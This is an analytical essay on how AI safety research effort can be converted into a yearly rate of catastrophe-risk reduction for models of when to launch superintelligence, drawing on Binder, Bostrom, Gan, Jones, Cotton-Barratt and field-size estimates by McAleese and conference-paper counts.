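# How fast AI safety research lowers risk: converting research effort into a yearly rate

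## What delay models need to know about safety research

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. Researchers look for ways to give systems the goals their developers intend, study what goes on inside them, and test them for dangerous behaviour. Proposals to slow or pause AI development depend heavily on this work, because extra time reduces the danger mainly if researchers use it to develop protections. How long a delay should last therefore depends on how fast research lowers the risk.

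Delay models find the best time to make a risky transition by weighing the risk that waiting removes against the harm of waiting. The transition is usually the launch of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The *transition risk*, p(t), is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens at time t. Research lowers p(t) from year to year. Until the launch, everyone faces a *background hazard*, the yearly probability of a loss that a successful launch would prevent or make much less likely. For humanity as a whole, that loss is extinction from some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic, and for a single person it is ordinary death.

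The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risk and step risk to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time spent in a state. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk arises only when the move to a new state begins, and it generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. A step risk alone therefore gives no reason to hurry or to wait. Waiting gives research time to lower the step risk, but it also prolongs exposure to the background hazard.

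### Binder's rule

The simplest model of when to launch a superintelligence is Binder's (2021), which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes as minimalist. Humanity faces a constant extinction hazard d each year and can launch one at any time. If the system is aligned, meaning it has the goals its builders intended, humanity is safe for good; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the probability of permanent safety.

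If nobody launches, humanity is still alive at time t with probability e^(−dt). A launch at that moment succeeds with probability 1 − p(t). The overall chance of the good ending is the product of the two:

W(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − p(t))

Now let transition risk fall exponentially, p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the *yearly rate*, the proportional fall in transition risk per year of waiting. For a humanity that has survived so far, a little more waiting does two things. It adds to the chance of success at the rate r × p, because research is removing risk. It also subtracts at the rate d × (1 − p), because some other disaster may strike a humanity that would have come through the launch. While p is high the gain is the larger of the two. The best moment to launch comes when they are equal, and solving r × p = d × (1 − p) gives

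p = d/(d + r)

In Binder's example, transition risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so the rule is to launch once transition risk has fallen to about 1%. That threshold doesn't depend on today's risk, which only determines how long the wait lasts.

If the hazard never fades, waiting forever is never best, because extinction would eventually be certain and any chance of success is better than that. The threshold depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears for its own existence faces a larger hazard than humanity does. If that hazard is 1% a year, the government's threshold is about 9%, nine times what is best for everyone. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could therefore raise the danger, if the technique brings transition risk below the level such a government accepts but leaves it above the level humanity should accept.

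### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom's first timing model takes a person-affecting stance, which means it counts only the interests of people who already exist, measured in expected remaining years of life. Before launch, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. A failed launch kills everyone. After a successful launch, much better medicine lowers the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today, where it stays for life.

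With so much life to gain, launching at once beats never launching as long as the risk is below about 97%. The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. If L(t) is the expected number of remaining life-years for a launch at time t, then

L(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the life that people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

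t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The best delay is zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom states progress as an annual fractional cut in risk, g, and converts it to r = −ln(1 − g). The values of g and r are nearly the same for small cuts (a 10% cut gives r = 0.105) but differ substantially for large ones (a 50% cut gives r = 0.693).

The delays below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume a starting risk of 50%. The third column, calculated from the formula, gives the transition risk at which further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

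| Yearly cut in risk | Yearly rate r | Risk at which to launch | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | none, launch at once |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2.303 | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 4.605 | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

The two models are mathematically similar. Bostrom's condition can be rearranged so that the best time to launch is when p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If m₁ is zero, this is Binder's rule with ordinary mortality in place of extinction. But ordinary mortality is 2.5% a year, while the hazard in Binder's example is 0.1%, twenty-five times smaller. The smaller hazard makes the best delay much longer. With Binder's hazard and the same 50% starting risk, the best delay is about 8.4 years for a 50% yearly cut, 38 years for a 10% cut, and 170 years for a 1% cut. In Bostrom's model, the best choice with a 1% cut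 is to launch immediately.

The gap comes from what each model counts. Binder's counts the survival of humanity and leaves out people who die of old age during the wait. Those people are the ones Bostrom's model counts, with no weight given to anyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the impersonal version, which would include future generations, to later work. A reader commenting on the online version of the paper objects that even people now alive want things that a count of life-years misses, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. That is a reason not to set policy from the 2.5% hazard alone, but it does not change the mathematics. Anyone who prefers a different hazard can substitute it, though they still need a value for r.

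### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

Bostrom points out that as safety research gets faster, the best wait first gets longer and then gets shorter, and the 50% case shows why.

Suppose a launch today carries a 50% risk, and research cuts that risk by 1% a year. Waiting one year then raises the chance of a successful launch by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have lived through a launch. Waiting loses about 1.25 percentage points of survival to gain 0.5, so it does more harm than good from the first day. If research instead cuts the risk by 50% a year, waiting is well worth it at first, because the risk falls from 50% to 25% in the first year, then to 12.5% and 6.25%. Before the fourth year is over, so little risk remains that halving it again would save fewer people than would die during another year of waiting.

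The best delay is longest when research cuts risk at a moderate yearly rate. From a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives no delay for yearly cuts below about 2.3% and a delay of 7.4 years for a cut of 4%. The delay peaks at about 9.6 years for cuts of 7% or 8%, then falls to 7.3 years at 20%. The effect of a factor-of-two error in the yearly rate therefore depends on the rate. Using 10% instead of 5% changes the best delay by about seven months, while using 4% instead of 2% changes it from zero to more than seven years.

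Research can achieve a lot even when the best delay is short. Launching at once with a 50% risk gives people an expected 700 further years of life. Waiting for the best moment raises that to about 910 years if research cuts risk by 10% a year, and to about 1,230 years if it cuts risk by 50% a year, even though the second wait is less than half as long.

The choice of values also matters most when research lowers risk slowly. When Bostrom discounts future life-years by 3% a year, the best delay jumps from zero to 29.1 years if research cuts risk by 1% a year, but stays at 3.9 years if it cuts risk by 50% a year. If he keeps the discounting and also counts life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now, the best delay at the 1% rate returns to zero. People with quite different values can therefore agree roughly on how long to wait only when research is fast.

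### A rate tied to the calendar

Neither model includes research effort. In both, transition risk depends only on the date, and the user supplies the rate r. A year therefore removes the same fraction of the risk whether ten people work on safety or ten thousand. Bostrom calls a 10% yearly cut "moderate" but doesn't derive it from anything researchers do. The paper also has a version in which the rate changes between stages of development, but the user still supplies the rate for each stage.

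*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of limits on the pace of AI development, states that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. In Gan's numerical scenario, a month of research at a lab's usual level removes 8.3% of every later hazard. Compounded over twelve months, that is a yearly cut of about 64%, which would be near the fast end of Bostrom's table. Gan derived the 8.3% from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI. The group had judged that a regime of outside risk assessors could bring the probability of catastrophe down from 75% to about 40%. Gan represented that regime as a twelve-month pause and solved for the monthly rate that would produce the fall, so any error in the forecast carries over to the 8.3%.

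Gan's model ties progress to the computing power that a lab devotes to safety. Raising safety research's share of the lab's computing power from the usual 5% to 100% makes safety knowledge grow about 2.7 times as fast. But the companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), makes explicit that learning depends on the *share* of computing power and not on its amount. Total computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, yet at a fixed share, safety knowledge grows no faster as a result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches the limiting case, in which the share and the yield of safety research are both constant and knowledge depends on calendar time alone. That simplification is reasonable for a takeoff lasting months, but much harder to defend for a ten-year delay, during which the field could grow severalfold.

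### Models in which safety costs resources

Some economists model safety as something society buys directly, rather than using a yearly rate of risk reduction. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), better technology makes people richer but also raises the yearly hazard of catastrophe. Society can lower the hazard by giving up consumption, either by spending on protective measures or by forgoing income from dangerous products. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and β is greater than both α and 1. In the paper's illustrative simulation, β is 2, so giving up a tenth of consumption lowers the hazard by 19%, whatever the year.

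In this model, time alone does not reduce the hazard. The hazard rises at first, while people are poorer and less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and falls in the long run as they get richer and more willing. Slowing technology can therefore postpone safety. If the danger comes from technologies that already exist, permanent stagnation even makes catastrophe certain, because people never become rich enough to remove the hazard. In a delay model, by contrast, things get safer while technology stands still.

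The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the stagnation result concerns state risk, while launching a superintelligence poses a transition risk. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard comes from developing new technology, complete stagnation becomes the safest path, and faster growth can raise or lower risk. In the later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they still find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero when some risky technology already exists.

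More importantly for converting research into a yearly rate, this model treats safety as a running expense, so the hazard returns to its old level as soon as society stops paying. Research accumulates, because a method discovered this year is still available next year. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) comes closer to modelling this accumulation. It considers a single extinction risk from AI, realised at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and lets part of that risk shrink exponentially with the total that society spends before then. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to about 0.67%.

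The curve is the same exponential that Binder and Bostrom use, but it depends on money spent instead of years, so a decade without spending leaves the risk unchanged. Jones has no measurement of effectiveness either. The simulations assume that spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from zero to 99% of the removable risk.

### From years to researcher-years

A delay model can keep its exponential curve and still respond to how much work people do, if the input is research effort. *Effort*, E(t), is the amount of safety research that people do per year, in full-time researcher-years. Two people who each spend half their time on safety for a year contribute one researcher-year between them. The symbol n stands for the continuous growth rate of effort, which is zero in a field of constant size. The *per-researcher rate*, k, is the proportion of the remaining risk that one researcher-year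 removes. In the simplest case, where every researcher-year is as productive as every other, the yearly rate is the product of the two:

r(t) = k × E(t)

Suppose 600 people work full time on safety and the yearly rate is 5%. Then k, the share of the remaining risk that one researcher-year removes, is 0.05 divided by 600, or about 0.008%. The absolute reduction depends on how much risk is left. A researcher-year at this k lowers transition risk by about 0.004 percentage points when the risk is 50%, but by less than 0.001 points when it is 10%.

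The example calculates k from an assumed yearly rate of 5%, so it can't show whether 5% is right. But anyone willing to assume a value for k can calculate the yearly rate for a field of any size. With the same k and a constant workforce, the yearly rate is 2.5% for 300 researchers, 10% for 1,200 and 20% for 2,400. In Bostrom's formula with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about 14 months for 300 researchers, 8.7 years for 600, 9.5 years for 1,200 and 7.7 years for 2,400. With fewer than about 280 researchers, the best delay is zero.

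## Choosing a relation between effort and risk

The formula r = kE gives the yearly rate when every researcher-year is equally productive. But AI safety research is growing, and later researcher-years may well achieve less than earlier ones. Several relations between effort and risk match today's yearly rate but lead to very different levels of risk ten years from now.

### Every researcher-year removes the same share of risk

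Research might follow r = kE if every year of a person's work dealt with the same share of the remaining ways a launch could go wrong. The transition risk at time t is then

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−kC(t))

where C(t) is the total number of researcher-years between today and t. Only the total matters, so a thousand people working for one year lower the risk exactly as much as a hundred people working for ten.

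If the field grows at a continuous rate n, effort after t years is E₀e^(nt), and the yearly rate grows just as fast:

r(t) = kE₀e^(nt)

The rate is constant only if the field stays the same size.

Gan's model uses the same exponential curve, with a stock of safety knowledge in place of kC(t), but that stock grows less than in proportion to effort. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which shares these equations, half of a lab's usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. Quadrupling the share therefore makes learning 1.5 times as fast, whereas quadrupling the workforce under r = kE makes it four times as fast.

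A yearly rate proportional to the size of the field becomes hard to believe if the field keeps growing for long. If the rate is 5% today and the field grows by 21% a year, the rate reaches 34% after ten years. After twenty years, a risk that started at 50% would have fallen to about 1 in 220,000.

### Progress gets harder

In most research, people make the easier discoveries first. To allow for this, let A stand for safety knowledge, set to 1 today and defined so that doubling it halves the risk:

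p = p₀/A

(A and β have different meanings here from those in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard formula above, where A was the general level of technology.) Because risk is inversely proportional to A, the yearly rate at which risk falls equals the rate at which A grows. Assume that this rate is

r = c × E^a × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the scale. The *duplication exponent*, a, is the percentage by which current progress rises when the number of people working at once rises by 1%. If a is 1, doubling the workforce doubles current progress, and if a is 0.5, it adds 41%. The *depletion exponent*, β, measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. If β is 1, doubling knowledge halves the rate at which the same people make progress. If β is 0 and a is 1, the equation reduces to r = kE.

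Now let effort grow steadily at the rate n. Growing effort pushes r up by a proportion an each year, while accumulating knowledge pulls it down by a proportion βr. When r is low, the upward push is stronger and r rises. When r is high, the downward pull is stronger and r falls. The two balance when

r = an/β

In this result, the yearly rate doesn't depend on the size of the field. A field of 600 people and a field of 6,000 end up with the same rate if both grow at the same pace and have the same exponents. The larger field will have brought the risk lower by any given date, but both fields remove the same percentage of their remaining risk each year.

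If effort stops growing, nothing offsets depletion. From that moment the rate declines as

r(t) = r₀/(1 + βr₀t)

so research continues to lower the risk, but ever more slowly.

With depletion, a steadily growing field therefore produces the constant yearly rate that Bostrom assumes, whereas without depletion the rate is constant only if the field doesn't grow. Anyone who applies a rate of 5% a year to a long delay needs to know whether that rate is based on a growing field or one that stays the same size.

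Economists use the same equation for the growth of ideas in general. Aschenbrenner applied it to safety technology in 2019, in a solo version of his growth model with Trammell. New safety ideas appear at the rate S^λ × B^φ, where S is the number of safety scientists and B is the stock of safety ideas. If a fixed share of the population works on safety, the stock eventually grows at λn/(1 − φ), or an/β in other symbols, where n in this model is the population growth rate. Population growth therefore sets the long-run pace. The AI safety field can grow faster than the population for many years by recruiting from other fields, but not forever.

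In the 2019 model, the hazard falls as some power of safety output, not necessarily as a simple inverse. If risk is proportional to 1/A^m, it eventually falls at a yearly rate of m × an/β, which is m times the rate for a simple inverse. The value of m matters when someone borrows β from another field. For example, a depletion exponent estimated from crop yields describes how much harder it becomes to raise yields. Using it with p = p₀/A assumes that doubling safety knowledge, measured in a comparable way, halves the risk of catastrophe.

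### Ten years from the same starting point

Suppose a field of 600 people does research that lowers transition risk at a yearly rate of 5%. Let a be 1, and let the field grow by 21% a year, an estimate of the recent growth of AI safety research. The continuous growth rate n is then ln 1.21, or about 0.191. Suppose also that the field has always grown at this pace, so the yearly rate of risk reduction has already settled at an/β. Then β is 0.191/0.05, or about 3.8.

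| Next ten years | Yearly rate at the end | Risk at the end, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues, no depletion | 34% | 0.22 |
| Growth continues, with depletion | 5% | 0.61 |
| Effort frozen today, no depletion | 5% | 0.61 |
| Effort frozen today, with depletion | 1.7% | 0.76 |

A risk of 50% would fall to about 11% in the top row, 30% in the two middle rows and 38% in the bottom row.

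In the depletion rows, with a equal to 1 and steady past growth, risk falls by the same proportion each time the field's cumulative researcher-years double. At a β of 3.8, each doubling removes about 17% of the remaining risk. A field that has grown to 600 people at this pace has used about 3,150 researcher-years. Another ten years at 600 people adds 6,000, making the total 2.9 times as large, or about one and a half doublings. Ten years of continued growth adds about 18,000, making the total 6.7 times as large, or about two and three-quarter doublings. Three times as much new work therefore removes 39% of the remaining risk instead of 24%.

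Under depletion, the per-researcher rate also falls over time. Today each researcher-year removes about 0.008% of the remaining risk. Ten years later, it takes about 4,000 people to produce the same yearly rate of 5%, so each removes only about 0.0012%. Applying today's k to the whole decade would give the top row of the table, where the remaining risk is barely a third of what it is under depletion.

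A one-time expansion still helps. If the field doubled to 1,200 people overnight and then kept growing by 21% a year, the yearly rate would jump to 10% and fall back to 5.4% within ten years. By then the risk would be 52% of today's instead of 61%. In the long run, the expansion would put the field about 3.6 years ahead of where it would have been, the time it takes to double at that growth rate.

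Slower growth in safety research lowers the yearly rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of worldwide research effort at less than 5% a year. If safety research slowed to 5% growth and β stayed at 3.8, the yearly rate would drop to 2.4% after ten years and eventually to 1.3%.

These figures assume that today's rate has already settled. Without that assumption, a rate of 5% and growth of 21% don't determine β. If β were 1, for example, the rate would still be rising from 5% towards 19%, and ten years of growth would leave 40% of today's risk. Someone who starts from an assumed rate for today therefore also needs an estimate of β, or evidence that the field has grown steadily for long enough for the rate to settle.

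### Linear progress over time

Some people expect research to remove the same number of percentage points of risk each year. In a 2022 analysis of how the arrival date of superintelligence affects existential risk, Stephen McAleese guessed that launching one then would carry a 50% risk and that each year of research would remove about one point. At that rate, solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. McAleese expected diminishing returns but thought two trends would roughly cancel them out. The number of researchers was growing, and their work would become more relevant as it became clearer which techniques the first superintelligence would use.

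A reader thought that reducing risk from 2% to 1% would probably take longer than reducing it from 50% to 49%, even with more researchers, unless their number grows exponentially. McAleese replied that he may have underestimated diminishing returns.

The formula r = kE shows how much the objection matters. Lowering the risk from 50% to 49% removes a fiftieth of it, while lowering it from 2% to 1% removes half. The second step takes 34 times as many researcher-years, even if progress never gets harder. For risk to fall by one percentage point every year, the workforce would have to grow by an average of about 8% a year over the 48 years between the two steps. That average is modest, but the growth would have to be oddly timed, rising from only 2% in the second year to 71% in the forty-ninth. With depletion, the later steps would need still more people.

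The choice of relation makes little difference for short delays when the starting risk is high. Over ten years, a fall of one percentage point a year lowers the risk from 50% to 40%, while cutting the remaining risk by 2% a year lowers it to 41%. The results differ more when the risk is low, which is also when it is best to launch in delay models that weigh humanity's survival.

### Logarithmic returns

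A better argument for a straight line comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015). *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argued that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it should rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the total resources they devote to it. Each doubling of total work then adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, whereas under p = p₀/A, in the example above, each doubling removes the same proportion of the remaining risk.

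When a field grows exponentially, its total work doubles at regular intervals. In a separate essay on the value of research, Cotton-Barratt showed that the yearly chance of success is then constant, measured as a share of the original uncertainty. If failure to solve the problem means catastrophe, transition risk falls in a straight line. Logarithmic returns produce that line only when the field grows exponentially, which is the exception McAleese's critic allowed for.

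The calculation needs only the total work so far, z, and the largest amount of work that the problem could plausibly require, y. If z has not been enough, the chance that the field succeeds by the time its total work reaches Z is

ln(Z/z)/ln(y/z)

With steady growth at the rate n, the yearly rate starts at n/ln(y/z). For a field growing by 21% a year, the starting rate is 4.1% if the problem could take up to 100 times the work done so far, 2.8% if it could take up to 1,000 times, and 1.4% if it could take up to a million times. An error of a factor of 10,000 in the upper limit changes the starting rate by only a factor of three. Cotton-Barratt also points out that guesses about how much more work a problem needs are very rough but, because of the logarithm, rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten.

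This is a rare case where we can derive a yearly rate from the growth of the field and a guess about the problem's difficulty, without separately assuming how much one researcher achieves. But this derivation assumes that the problem has a solution and that researchers could find it at any time.

With logarithmic returns, a starting rate of 5% implies an upper limit of only about 45 times the work done so far. After ten years of growth, the risk would be 0.50 of today's, compared with 0.61 under p = p₀/A. With effort frozen, it would be 0.72, compared with 0.76. The two relations are hard to tell apart over a decade. After twenty years of growth, however, logarithmic returns bring the risk to zero, while p = p₀/A leaves more than a third of it. The risk reaches zero only because the logarithmic relation assumes that the problem can't need more work than the upper limit, y.

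With logarithmic returns, a researcher-year also lowers risk less when more work will be done in total. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how much more safety work would take place if human-level AI arrived in 20 to 70 years instead of within 20 years. The five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much, with a median of 10. At the median, and leaving aside differences in relevance, an extra unit of work is ten times as likely to change the outcome if human-level AI arrives within 20 years as it is if AI arrives in 20 to 70 years.

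### Problems that are either solved or unsolved

Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns builds on a threshold model, which *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes in detail. Each problem has a difficulty D. Effort below D achieves nothing, and effort of D or more solves the problem completely. The paper's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture, a claim about prime numbers. Nobody knows D in advance, so the expected chance of success rises smoothly with effort, even though the problem is solved all at once when effort reaches D.

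The essay gets logarithmic returns by spreading D evenly on a logarithmic scale. It also considers a Pareto distribution, which suits someone who has no idea of even the scale of the problem. After z units of work without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/z, where α is a constant. In a steadily growing field, one year's effort is about n times all past effort, so the yearly rate settles at αn. This equals an/β when a = 1 and α = 1/β. A field that makes steady but increasingly difficult progress can therefore have the same curve of expected risk as a field that is waiting for a single breakthrough.

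The decision about when to launch depends on whether people can recognise the breakthrough when it comes. If everyone can, a developer doesn't need to choose a date in advance and can wait for the solution, or give up if waiting is no longer worthwhile. The curve p(t) then gives only the chance that a date chosen today turns out to be too early. If nobody can tell whether a proposed solution works, p(t) is the risk that people face at launch, and the usual delay models apply.

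A threshold can also make early progress a poor guide to later progress. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work, so even with luck the task can't be finished with less work than that. If safety research is like this, the yearly rate could be close to zero for years and then become large. A delay model that assumed today's low rate would last might favor launching at once, just before research began to lower risk substantially.

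Some problems have no solution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is soluble and that, if it is, its difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 100 times the work done so far. With total work growing 21% a year, the yearly rate starts at about 2.1%, half the rate for a problem that is certainly soluble. Failure is evidence that the problem is hard or impossible, so if total work grows tenfold without success, which takes about 12 years, the chance that the problem is soluble falls from one half to one third.

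A moderate starting risk can reflect a similar split. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a middling chance of a very good future may combine some chance that success is almost impossible with some chance that it is very easy. Extra work changes little in either case, and Forethought concludes that this possibility lowers the value of such work by a real but modest amount. For transition risk, the extreme case is a 50% risk made up of a 50% chance that AI will be safe anyway and a 50% chance that no research can make it safe. The yearly rate would then be zero, however large the field became.

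### Where p = p₀/A fails

The formula p = p₀/A lets knowledge push the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. It is a poor assumption if research can't reach part of the risk. A developer might ignore the safety methods that researchers have found, for example, or someone might deliberately use a well-understood system to cause a catastrophe. Jones allows for this with a floor that no amount of spending can remove. If u is the share of today's risk that lies beyond the reach of research, the corresponding formula is

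p = p₀ × [u + (1 − u)/A]

If u is one half, which matches Jones's baseline, and knowledge grows by 5% a year, total risk at first falls by 2.5% a year. That rate drops to 1.9% after ten years and 1.3% after twenty. A starting risk of 50% falls to 40% after ten years and never goes below 25%. A constant yearly rate fitted to the first few years would therefore overstate the benefit of a long delay.

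The opposite pattern can occur when a safe launch requires researchers to solve many separate problems. If there are ten independent problems, each with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk is 99.9%. Halving the danger from every problem lowers the total only to 94%. A second halving lowers it to 74%, and a third to 48%. Total risk hardly moves at first because any one failure is enough to cause catastrophe. The formula p = p₀/A would have halved the total at every step.

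Safety knowledge may also lose value as AI changes. In Gan's baseline, it neither decays nor becomes less useful for more capable systems, although a separate part of the study relaxes both assumptions. If some knowledge goes out of date each year, a steadily growing field still settles at a yearly rate of an/β, but at a higher level of risk than otherwise. In a field of constant size, progress slows until new discoveries only replace outdated knowledge, after which waiting no longer lowers the risk.

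## Measuring research effort and its growth

To turn research into a yearly rate, a delay model needs today's research effort and its growth rate. A count that misses the same half of the field every year still gives the right growth rate. It understates today's effort by a factor of two, but this does no harm if the conversion factor k is calculated from the same count. If k is calculated from a list of 600 researchers and then applied to a fuller list of 1,200, the yearly rate doubles even though the amount of research hasn't changed. The growth rate is wrong when the share of the field that the count covers changes from year to year.

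The figures below are for human effort only, without the research that AI systems now do.

### A count of organisations

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed the known safety organisations and their founding dates, then guessed intuitively how many full-time workers each had after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 full-time workers in 2025. About 500 more people work on policy, governance and advocacy. An exponential curve fitted to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 grows by 21% a year, and the number of technical organisations grows by 24% a year.

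The technical figure is the natural one to use for E, since governance work mostly lowers risk by other routes, such as getting developers to adopt the methods that researchers find. It is also more reliable. The total for non-technical staff rose from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, and some of that rise probably comes from a more generous definition. For example, McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) conservatively estimates 5 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, while the 2025 list has 25. A researcher at the centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the 25 to about six. McAleese also gives a growth rate of about 30% for non-technical staff, but it comes from a straight-line fit, and a straight line has no constant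 percentage growth.

Individual guesses on the technical side can be far off too. The first version listed Apart Research, which runs hackathons, in two rows, one with 10 people and one with 40. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced them with one row with 30 people.

### Growth inside organisations

A more serious fault in the 21% growth figure is that it leaves out hiring by existing organisations. McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 size for each year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the data from 2010 onwards. All the measured growth therefore comes from new organisations.

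The model makes the early field look too big. It estimates that about 50 people were working on existential risk from AI in 2015. A reader who remembered that year would have guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. Reaching 604 people in ten years requires growth of 28% a year from a start of 50, or 35% from a start of 30.

Adding up the technical table by founding date also makes recent growth look too slow. It gives 386 people in 2022 and 604 in 2025, an increase of 16% a year. But McAleese counted about 300 people in 2022, which implies growth of 26% a year. That count covered fewer organisations, so 26% is probably a little high, but 16% is almost certainly too low.

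McAleese has also revised the figures for past years upward. The 2022 series had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 series has more than 100 for the same year. One reader inferred that McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the 2025 count probably misses people too. The reader suggested that the true number is 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical workers in 2025.

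Part of the revision comes from a change in method. The 2022 series assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, whereas the revision gives organisations their full size from the start, which raises every early figure. The revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than they look. There is more direct evidence from a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who estimated that it has 18 technical workers, where the list has 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups are missing.

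Some errors instead make the count too high. MATS (a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors), Apart Research and three similar organisations account for 83 of the 604 workers, although they mainly train, host or support other researchers.

### Safety staff at AI companies

The biggest gap may be inside the AI companies. McAleese's technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It includes only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. McAleese estimated the teams' sizes partly from published research and acknowledged that the numbers could be too low because the companies have grown so quickly.

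The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) reported about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese counts 85 at the same four companies. Replacing 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890.

That substitution is probably too generous. Olson's counting method isn't public, and "safety" at a company can cover content moderation and policy as well as research on catastrophic risk. The counts also vary widely, from two or three people at xAI to around 200 at OpenAI.

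Publication counts can't show what share of AI companies' research effort goes to safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site that Finke hadn't included, and that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the total leaves it out.

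### Safety papers have grown much faster

A 2026 classification of conference papers produced very different results. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, a category separate from fairness, truthfulness and general reliability.

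| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2025 the number of safety papers grew by about 109% a year, more than doubling annually, against 21% for McAleese's headcount.

Some of the difference comes from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, or 29% more each year. The number of safety papers would have grown just as fast even if their share had stayed constant. Safety researchers have also long published on blogs and as preprints, and when they start submitting the same kind of work to conferences, the count rises without any extra research.

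Most of the rest comes from people outside McAleese's list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. Both counts are minimums because the search covered only a set list of organisations and the most visible parts of each paper. Papers with such a link grew by about 63% a year, from a base of only five. The other 800 or so papers in 2026 came mostly from researchers who may spend only part of their time on safety.

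It is hard to say how much of this effort bears on catastrophic risk. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness (making systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) make up 73% of the safety papers. All four can help prevent catastrophe, but they also help companies build products that work properly. Papers on topics tied more closely to catastrophe are rare. Across all years, 34 cover scheming and deception by AI systems and 9 cover control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it has bad goals). Counting conference papers surely understates the amount of work in those areas, since much of it appears elsewhere.

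An effort series can include outside researchers but give their work less weight. Nobody has measured how much work goes into a typical safety paper, but if each takes one researcher-year, the 800 outside papers represent 800 researcher-years, more than McAleese's entire technical count. If this outside work also doubles every year while the dedicated field of 600 grows by 21%, the growth of total effort depends on the weight. Total effort grows by 30% a year if an outside researcher-year lowers transition risk a tenth as much as one from the dedicated field, and by 53% if it lowers risk half as much.

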